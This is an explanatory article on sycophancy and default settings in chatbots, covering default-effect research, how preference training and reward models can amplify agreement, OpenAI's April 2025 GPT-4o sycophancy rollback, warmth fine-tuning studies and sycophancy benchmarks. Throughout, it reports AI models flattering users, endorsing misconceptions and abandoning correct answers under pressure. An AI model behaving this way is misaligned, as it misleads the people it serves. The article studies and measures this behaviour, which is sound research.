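# Sycophancy and default settings in chatbots: how small design choices shape what users are told

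## What sycophancy and default settings are in a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Sycophancy is such a model's tendency to side with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence or the merits justify. A default is any setting, model, style or way of framing an answer that a user gets without choosing it. Both can change what people believe and decide, even when the chatbot says nothing false.

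Suppose a woman who has worked in a hospital's IT department for nine years tells a chatbot that a young software company has offered her a job with a fifth more pay, plus stock options. She says she is leaning towards taking it and asks what to consider. The first three paragraphs of the reply cover the salary, the quicker learning and the chance that the options become valuable. The fourth mentions, in half a sentence, that such options often end up worthless and that she would stop building up her hospital pension. A button under the reply is labelled "Help me write my resignation letter". Every statement in the reply is true, but a friend who began with the pension might have led her towards a different decision.

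The tilt may have come from the leaning she announced or from an upbeat manner that every user of the product gets. The button also nudges in the same direction, whatever the text above it contains. Telling these causes apart requires examining each part of the product separately.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The bottom layer of a chatbot is the pretrained model, a network that a developer has trained to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. The developer's choice of collection determines which languages the model handles well, where its information stops, and which associations it produces most readily. If the collection contains more stories of start-ups that succeeded than of ones that failed, the model becomes more likely to continue a text about a start-up with the phrasing of a success story, even if nobody intended it.

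Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. Typically, people or other models compare candidate responses, and the developer converts their judgements into a reward signal, a score used to make some responses more likely than others. This process shapes the assistant's tone, the length of its responses, and how readily it contradicts a user or commits to a recommendation. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The survey measured expert opinion and did not test the cause directly.

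The company that builds the product (the operator, which is often not the model's developer) then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The user usually doesn't see these instructions. They can set a persona, rule out topics, limit the length of replies or name the products to mention first.

Many chatbots also have a memory. The software stores notes from earlier conversations and inserts them before the new message, and these notes determine the assumptions about the person on which the answer is based. If the hospital worker complained about her manager in March, the complaint may affect an answer in June.

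The last of these is the interface, which determines which model loads when the program opens, whether sources appear beside the answer, and whether the user sees one reply or several. Suggestion features, such as the resignation-letter button, are also part of the interface. They offer text for the user to accept, including autocomplete, ready-made replies and follow-up questions.

When the user presses enter, the model receives the system prompt, the stored notes and the conversation as one long text, and she may have written only a small part of it. She can usually switch memory off or pick another model from a menu, and she can always ask for the case against leaving, but she can't change the operator's system prompt or the model's training.

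### What counts as sycophancy

In the dictionary sense, a sycophant flatters the powerful for personal gain. Ye and colleagues found in a review of 70 papers that AI researchers have largely dropped the motive from the definition. These researchers treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs because in most studies they can't observe intent directly. The harder task is distinguishing sycophancy from tact, and from agreement with someone who happens to be right.

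Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test for sycophancy with three conditions that must all hold. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-assessment. Second, the response shifts towards that cue. Third, the shift reduces accuracy or independent reasoning, or leaves out a correction that was due. To judge the third condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different.

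Li and colleagues apply the test to excerpts from ChatGPT conversations. They consider it legitimate that ChatGPT encouraged one user, who was unsure about a conceptual framing, in a way that supported further thought. Another user disputed an earlier suggestion by appealing to an assumption about what a professor believed. ChatGPT's reply fails the test because it abandoned the earlier position and praised the user's judgement, with no sign that anything had prompted ChatGPT to reconsider the claim.

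Under this test, the job reply is sycophantic only if the woman's leaning changed it and a good adviser would have said more about the pension. If an undecided user would have received the same four paragraphs, the reply may be just as lopsided, but because of a default rather than sycophancy.

Both work through framing, which means the selection, order and emphasis of true statements in an answer. Specialists consider framing at least as sycophantic as open agreement. Ye and colleagues asked respondents to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Subtle ways of favouring a user's position, such as choosing information to support it, averaged 1.20, and overt ones averaged 1.13.

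### Between lying and open persuasion

Steering by selection, emphasis or preselection differs from both lying and open persuasion. A liar asserts what he believes to be false. Someone who persuades openly states a position and argues for it, so the listener knows to be on guard. A reader who checks every sentence of the job reply finds nothing to correct, and she has no stated position to argue against.

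The lines between open persuasion, steering and lying are blurred, because where a reply falls depends on the question and on what the user knows about who arranged the answer. For example, a bank might use a system prompt to make its website assistant mention the bank's own savings account first. When a customer asks where to keep an emergency fund, the assistant accurately describes the account, which pays 3% interest with instant access, but omits a rival that pays 4%. Most people will take this for a sales pitch because it appears under the bank's logo, so it is close to open persuasion. The same reply would be steering if it came from a general-purpose assistant whose maker takes an undisclosed fee from the bank. If the customer had asked for the *best* rate, the reply would be very close to a lie, because it would imply, without saying so, that no better rate exists.

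### Why defaults work on people

The default effect is people's tendency to keep an option because someone preselected it. In an everyday example from Columbia Business School, people accept a default every time they click "next" during a software installation. People keep defaults partly because changing them takes the effort of finding the menu and working out what the alternatives do.

People also read a default as advice. They infer that whoever set it thought it suitable, so its influence depends on trust and weakens when they suspect that person's goals differ from their own. The default also becomes the reference point against which people judge the alternatives. Because losses affect people more than equal gains, they give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain. A user accustomed to warm replies will tend to notice that a brisker style is less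 warm before noticing that it saves time.

The four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* found that a default had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. Defaults are the best-known kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it, but whether they already wanted the option does. If that carries over to chatbots, a label reading "this is the default style" would do little by itself to reduce the default's influence.

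### How large the effect is

The standard demonstration of how defaults affect choices is a study of organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Switching from the default took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap.

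Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Where people had to opt in, consent ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. Where the law presumed consent, it was 85.9% in Sweden, the lowest figure, and above 98% in most of the others. However, "consent" in an opt-out country means only that a person has not objected, and actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent was associated with about 16% more donors, or 16.4 per million people compared with 14.1. Families in most countries can still refuse, and *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

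*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, including Johnson, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. People chose the preselected option more often under opt-out designs than under opt-in designs, with an effect size of d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, preselecting an option increased its uptake by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely across the datasets, with 46 showing a significant positive effect, ten showing no significant effect, and two showing a significant effect in the opposite direction.

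To find out why, two trained coders rated each study on how much its default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the status quo, and how much effort switching took. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but the studies seldom varied it much, so this is weak evidence that effort is unimportant. Real institutions vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement.

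Publication bias can distort any such average. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will overstate the true effect, and so will an average that pools them. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found that, if anything, larger effects were missing from the literature, though they urged caution about the check.

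Researchers have publicly disputed how well nudges work in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.45, or 0.43 in the later version that their critics quote. The average for defaults was higher, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, and conceded that the true average was probably lower than their estimate.

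Two replies appeared in July 2022. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) averaged over several statistical models of how results go missing, and the overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. It is easy to read too much into the title, because the corrected data for all nudges combined were about equally compatible with an effect and with none. They did find evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information or reminders. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the odds were about three to one in favour of a real effect.

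Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. This endorsement is less independent than it looks, because they cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues to support it, and because Goldstein, of the organ-donation study, was a co-author.

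Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the models behind the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Of the observed results, 91% are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative ones. These may exist, but the data alone cannot rule out that most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

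There is good evidence that defaults affect what people choose, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a default experiment repeated in eleven participant pools, ten of which showed the effect, with sizes from about 0.2 to 0.9. It also cites a trial in which mailing people a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment lowered attendance. The appointment was hardly a default in the strict sense, because people who did nothing still went unscreened. A chatbot's preset model or tone does meet the strict definition, because users get it if they do nothing. However, none of these experiments involved chatbots, and 0.68 would be a poor estimate of the effect of any particular chatbot setting.

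### Towards the user's view, or towards one view

Sycophancy moves the answer towards the user's view, while a default moves many users towards the same view. A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Place opinions on some question on a scale from 0 to 100, and let *m* be the point that the evidence supports. A user who holds view *x* receives an answer at

*a* = *m* + *s*(*x* − *m*) + *b*

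where *s* is the degree of sycophancy and *b* is a tilt that every user gets. Say the evidence supports 50, two users start at 30 and 70, and each moves halfway towards the answer. With no sycophancy and no tilt, they end at 40 and 60. With full sycophancy (*s* = 1) they stay at 30 and 70, each having heard their own opinion back. With no sycophancy and a tilt of 10 they end at 45 and 65, closer together than they began, but around a centre that has moved from 50 to 55.

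Sycophancy and default settings also require different tests. Researchers often test for sycophancy with paired prompts that are identical except for the user's stated view. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels out the tilt, *b*, so a model with a strong tilt and no sycophancy passes. Detecting the tilt requires comparing the answers with something outside the pair, such as an independent standard or a version of the product with a different default.

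## How training on users' approval makes a model agreeable

Developers do not choose a model's degree of sycophancy, the *s* in the formula above. Some of it emerges during post-training, when the people judging answers may slightly prefer those that agree with the user, and the model can develop a strong tendency to agree as a result.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one. For the hospital worker's question about her job offer, one answer might start by congratulating her and the other by discussing her pension. The rater doesn't know how the start-up will fare, so the more pleasant answer has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its advice.

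Raters can't read every answer that a model writes in training. Developers therefore fit a second network, the reward model, to the choices that raters have already made. It receives a message and an answer, and it outputs a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

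Here *P*(*A* over *B*) is the probability that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B*, *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the two answers' scores, and exp(*z*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for *A* gives 73%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the congratulations. The formula then fits best if that answer scores about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The gap is the same whatever the raters' reasons. Some may have found the answer kinder, while others may share the woman's optimism about start-ups. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the message also judges the answers, because a user who holds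 a misconception will tend to mark down an answer that corrects it. They did not test this, but the thumbs-up button in a chatbot does ask the user who wrote the message to judge the answer.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Shapira and colleagues write the goal as maximising

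average *r* − (1/*β*) × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started. The number *β* sets the strength of the optimisation, because a large *β* makes moving away cheap. This problem has an exact solution. The new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(*βr*), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

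If a model congratulates in half of its drafts and brings up the pension in the other half, a gap of 0.41 with *β* = 1 raises the share of congratulations to 60%, which matches the raters' split. The share reaches 88% with *β* = 5 and 98% with *β* = 10, although four raters in ten preferred the other answer. If the model had congratulated in only one draft in a hundred, *β* = 5 would raise the share to about 7%, so this stage changes a model much less if it already gives the correction reliably.

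Scores vary both among answers that agree with a user's false belief and among answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreeing is positively correlated with exp(*βr*) among the starting model's own drafts, where *r* is a draft's score and *β* is the strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation, agreement increases if the agreeing drafts have a higher mean score than the correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing drafts with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing drafts score lower on average.

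If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correct answers equals the average log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between votes for and against the agreeing answer, over all pairs of one agreeing and one correct answer. A majority of raters who favour agreement is therefore not enough to create a gap in its favour, because firm rejection of a few flagrant cases can outweigh a slight preference for agreement in many others. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% do in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute about 0.2 each, or 1.8 together, and the tenth contributes −2.9. The average is negative, so weak optimisation would make the model *less* sycophantic.

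### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to examine this effect in detail in real training data, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all deferred to users. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user challenged Claude 1.3, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

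To look for a cause of sycophancy, researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer raters preferred. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features with the strongest effect. Raters were also more likely to prefer an answer if it was more truthful.

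Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures come from a stress test in which the researchers chose the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each endorsement.

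Newer data suggest a weaker preference for validating answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

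Much of this preference was also harmless, since the gap was often large where the user was right. The datasets differed where the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. The choice of raters and their instructions may therefore matter as much as any general human liking for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even well-founded approval could teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward than the raters intended, but they did not test this by training models on the data.

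Shapira and colleagues measured how reward models score agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored all the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more likely to be truthful on the rest.

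This split helps explain why optimisation had mixed effects in the 2023 study. Choosing the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, from up to 32 candidates, reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased two kinds, including one that choosing the top-scoring answer had reduced. The effect depends on which questions the training contains and on how the optimisation works. A reward model can favour the truth on most questions and still train a model to defer to users on the rest.

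Developers also use language models to grade answers against written criteria. To study what happens when those criteria name an appealing value, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong.

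For each of 20 values, researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on instructions that stressed the value and another on instructions that stressed its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew to 1.66 points by step 500 and 2.95 points by step 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The rate for a copy with neutral instructions was 37.9%. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and when they tested 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can grow with training, but not how common it is.

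### When accuracy and approval compete

Developers seldom train on one score. They combine several signals, each with a weight, and the weights decide which answer wins when the signals disagree. In an invented example with two signals, a correct but unwelcome answer scores 1.0 on accuracy and 0.5 on approval. An agreeable, weaker answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy has weight *a* and approval has weight *p*, the totals are

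correct answer: 1.0*a* + 0.5*p*

agreeable answer: 0.4*a* + 0.9*p*

If *p* and *a* are the weights on approval and accuracy, the agreeable answer scores 0.4*p* higher on approval and 0.6*a* lower on accuracy, so its total is higher once *p* is more than 1.5 times *a*. Suppose the developer starts with equal weights, and two teams each propose adding 0.3 to the weight on approval.

| Weight on approval (accuracy = 1) | Correct answer | Agreeable answer |
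|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (before) | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 1.3 (either change alone) | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 1.6 (both changes) | 1.80 | 1.84 |

Each team can test its own change and truthfully report that the correct answer still scores highest, even though the changes together make a wrong answer score higher. Lowering the weight on accuracy would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the weights matters.

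### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, and the fullest record is the company's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, staff typically tested many small training changes separately and then merged them. The reinforcement learning combined signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

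The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. The company also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

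Before release, the new version generally did well on the standard test sets, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get a different version of a product, the small group that received the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model at length, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

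OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, since the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake in the whole episode was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. The A/B results were also suspect because the test measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new training signal had also come from thumbs ratings, so the test could hardly detect that the model had become too agreeable.

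The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened much of the effect without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

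OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but tentative. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The two accounts also leave it unclear whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was new. The first describes such feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes it as an addition in this update. The company later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

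### Agreement from earlier stages of training

Training on preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up with three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy of the model after each training stage. The researchers ran three tests on every copy to measure whether it abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

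After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, scores rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, from between 41% and 53% to between 74% and 84%. On the first test, however, supervised fine-tuning made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer. The largest rise after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's score on the opinion test, which went from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

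In contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which used a different measurement of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, reports that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. This stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The best predictor of the result was how much more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was than the model that wrote the rejected ones. The larger this difference, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

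Neither result shows how users' votes affect a model. In Tülu 3, an AI judge picked the preferred answers, and no stage of the training resembled collecting thumbs-up votes from hundreds of millions of users. But Yang and colleagues' work makes it hard to believe that a developer could remove sycophancy by fixing the reward signal alone. OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models. If an existing model is agreeable, a model trained on its answers can become agreeable too, before anyone collects a vote.

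### Training a model to be warm

Fine-tuning on examples alone, with no reward signal, can make a model more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from 1,617 real conversations. They instructed GPT-4o to make every answer warmer, with more empathy and validating language, without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

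The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warm models made more errors on all four. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.43. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than these averages.) The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example that most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one may begin by calling it "an interesting response".

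The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals, or 12.1 if the message was also emotional. They already made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no view, so only around 4 of the 11 points come from siding with the user, and the rest come from ordinary unreliability.

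Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the warm models' higher error rates. Using a system prompt to request warmth, instead of fine-tuning for it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

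### Separating warmth from agreement

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They rebuilt the training set with nearly ten times as many conversations and added a control missing from the earlier study, in which models were trained on the original ChatGPT answers with no change of tone. Across three models, training on the unchanged answers harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama, for instance, lost 14 points on school mathematics with the unchanged answers but gained 2 with the warm ones. They conclude that training on casual, many-turn conversations made the models worse at short factual tasks.

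Both findings may be right. Small models may lose more of their skills when training shifts to new material, and two of the three models that Shi and colleagues trained have only 8 billion parameters. The cold control in the earlier study used larger models and far fewer conversations. The newer study is also a poor guide to sycophancy, because its models sided with the user on more than 93% of the sycophancy questions before any extra training, which left little room for warmth to make them worse.

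A second experiment by the same team addresses more directly whether developers can train warmth without agreement. The researchers built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, and produced two versions from the same user prompts. In one, every answer was warm. In the other, answers were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm for messages that invited sycophancy. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the honesty scores of all three models by 9 to 23 points. With the varied tone, one model gained 20 points and the others lost 6 and 8. Uniform warmth therefore reduced honesty even when the training material suited the tasks, and varying the tone avoided much of that loss.

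Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), as described by Ye and colleagues, found that models internally represent sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately, and that researchers can turn either up or down without changing the other. Praise is not the same as warmth, but the result makes it less likely that every pleasing behaviour comes from a single source. Specialists surveyed by Ye and colleagues disagreed about whether a softened or reassuring tone counts as sycophantic.

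A developer who wants both warmth and accuracy probably has to train for both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but leave open whether this would work. In tests by Shi and colleagues, neither instructions nor training examples came close to removing sycophancy. Under the most effective prompt, GPT-4o mini still gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Training Llama on examples with a varied tone, including firm ones, helped less than that prompt, reducing how often it sided with the user on the sycophancy questions from 96% to about 90%.

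## How tests measure a model's agreement with its user

A sycophancy score, such as the 90% for Llama in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, depends on the test as well as the model. Most tests change what the user says and record how the answer changes. The user may object to an answer, state a view before asking, or describe a quarrel from the other side. Other tests compare a model's advice with what people wrote about the same problem. These methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

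### Objecting to an answer

In the most direct test, researchers ask a model a question and then disagree with its answer. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured it for ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using mathematics problems and medical questions with reference answers.

The objections came in four strengths. The mildest only contradicted the model, and stronger ones added a claim to expertise, then an argument, then an invented citation. Yang and colleagues, who reused the protocol, explain that the objections always pushed away from the model's first answer. The user argued for a plausible wrong answer if the model had been correct and for the correct answer if it had been wrong, with made-up support in both cases.

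Fanous and colleagues call a change from a wrong answer to a right one *progressive* sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong *regressive* sycophancy. Answers changed in 58.19% of cases, 43.52% progressively and 14.66% regressively, so about three-quarters of the changes were improvements. Of the three models, Gemini had the highest total rate, 62.47%, but the lowest regressive rate, 9.25%. Whether it ranks as the most or least sycophantic therefore depends on whether progressive changes count as sycophancy.

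A change from a wrong answer to the right one can arguably count as sycophancy. The user's evidence was fake, so a model that accepted an invented citation may simply have deferred to the user. A flip rate can't separate this from a case where the model checked its work and found a mistake.

The regressive rate also depends on how often the model was initially right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and abandons 18 of those answers under pressure, while another answers 40 correctly and abandons 12. The second model abandons a larger share of its correct answers, 30% compared with 20%. It still looks firmer, because the regressive rate is measured over all 100 questions and is 12% for the second model and 18% for the first.

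Mistakes in grading can distort the flip rate too. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a newer sycophancy benchmark, repeated the SycEval test on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. At the strongest level of objection, GPT-4o, the grader in the original study, flagged 93 flips. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, it flagged 40. The researchers then read the 20 of those 40 exchanges that their own judge, another language model, had cleared. In nine, GPT-5.6 Luna had corrected a wrong answer. In the other 11, it had kept a correct answer, but Gemini had marked it wrong because of its wording or format.

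Their judge also flagged 37 exchanges that Gemini's grading did not count as flips. In these mild cases, the model reached the right conclusion but flattered the user, hedged or accepted a false premise.

### Stating a view in advance

Paired prompts can measure agreement without the user objecting to anything. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) used them to test 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 fields. One version of each question was neutral, and the other ended with a confident expert endorsing a wrong option. On a medical question, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician who was sure the answer was B.

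The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the expert's wrong option. It was 94% for the smallest model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and 80% for GPT-4, from 2023. Among newer models, it was 16% for GPT-4o, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4% for GPT-5.

These figures include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-5 chose the expert's option 47 times, but on 35 of those it had chosen the same option without hearing from the expert. It switched from the right answer to the expert's wrong one on only seven questions out of 1,302, whereas GPT-4 did so on 698. Measured by these switches, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is even larger than it is by follow rate.

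For most of the models, Celebi and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. When the expert spoke, GPT-4's probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 on average, and its probability for the expert's option rose by 0.69. For GPT-4.1, the changes were 0.01 and 0.02. These measurements can detect shifts too small to change the final answer.

The subject of the question also mattered. GPT-5 never followed the expert on elementary mathematics but did so on 9% of questions about obscure global facts. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models defer most where they are least certain, which would be sensible behavior in a person.

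### When changing an answer is rational

A user's opinion is evidence, even if it is weak evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives answer A a probability of 70%. A user who is right about such questions 60% of the time says the answer is B. If A is true, there is a 40% chance that this user says B. If B is true, the chance is 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

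*P*(A, given that the user says B) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%

A model that drops from 70% to 35% has moved 35 points when the evidence justified about 9, which is about 26 too many. A model that stays at 70% also makes a mistake by ignoring what the user knows, but it would get a perfect score on a flip test.

Atwell and colleagues (2025) built a framework on this distinction called BASIL (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs). As Ye and colleagues describe it, the framework defines sycophancy as how much further a model shifts towards the user's position than a Bayesian reasoner would on the same evidence. In the example, the first 9 points are learning and the remaining 26 are sycophancy. The method needs no answer key, so researchers can apply it to forecasts or matters of opinion.

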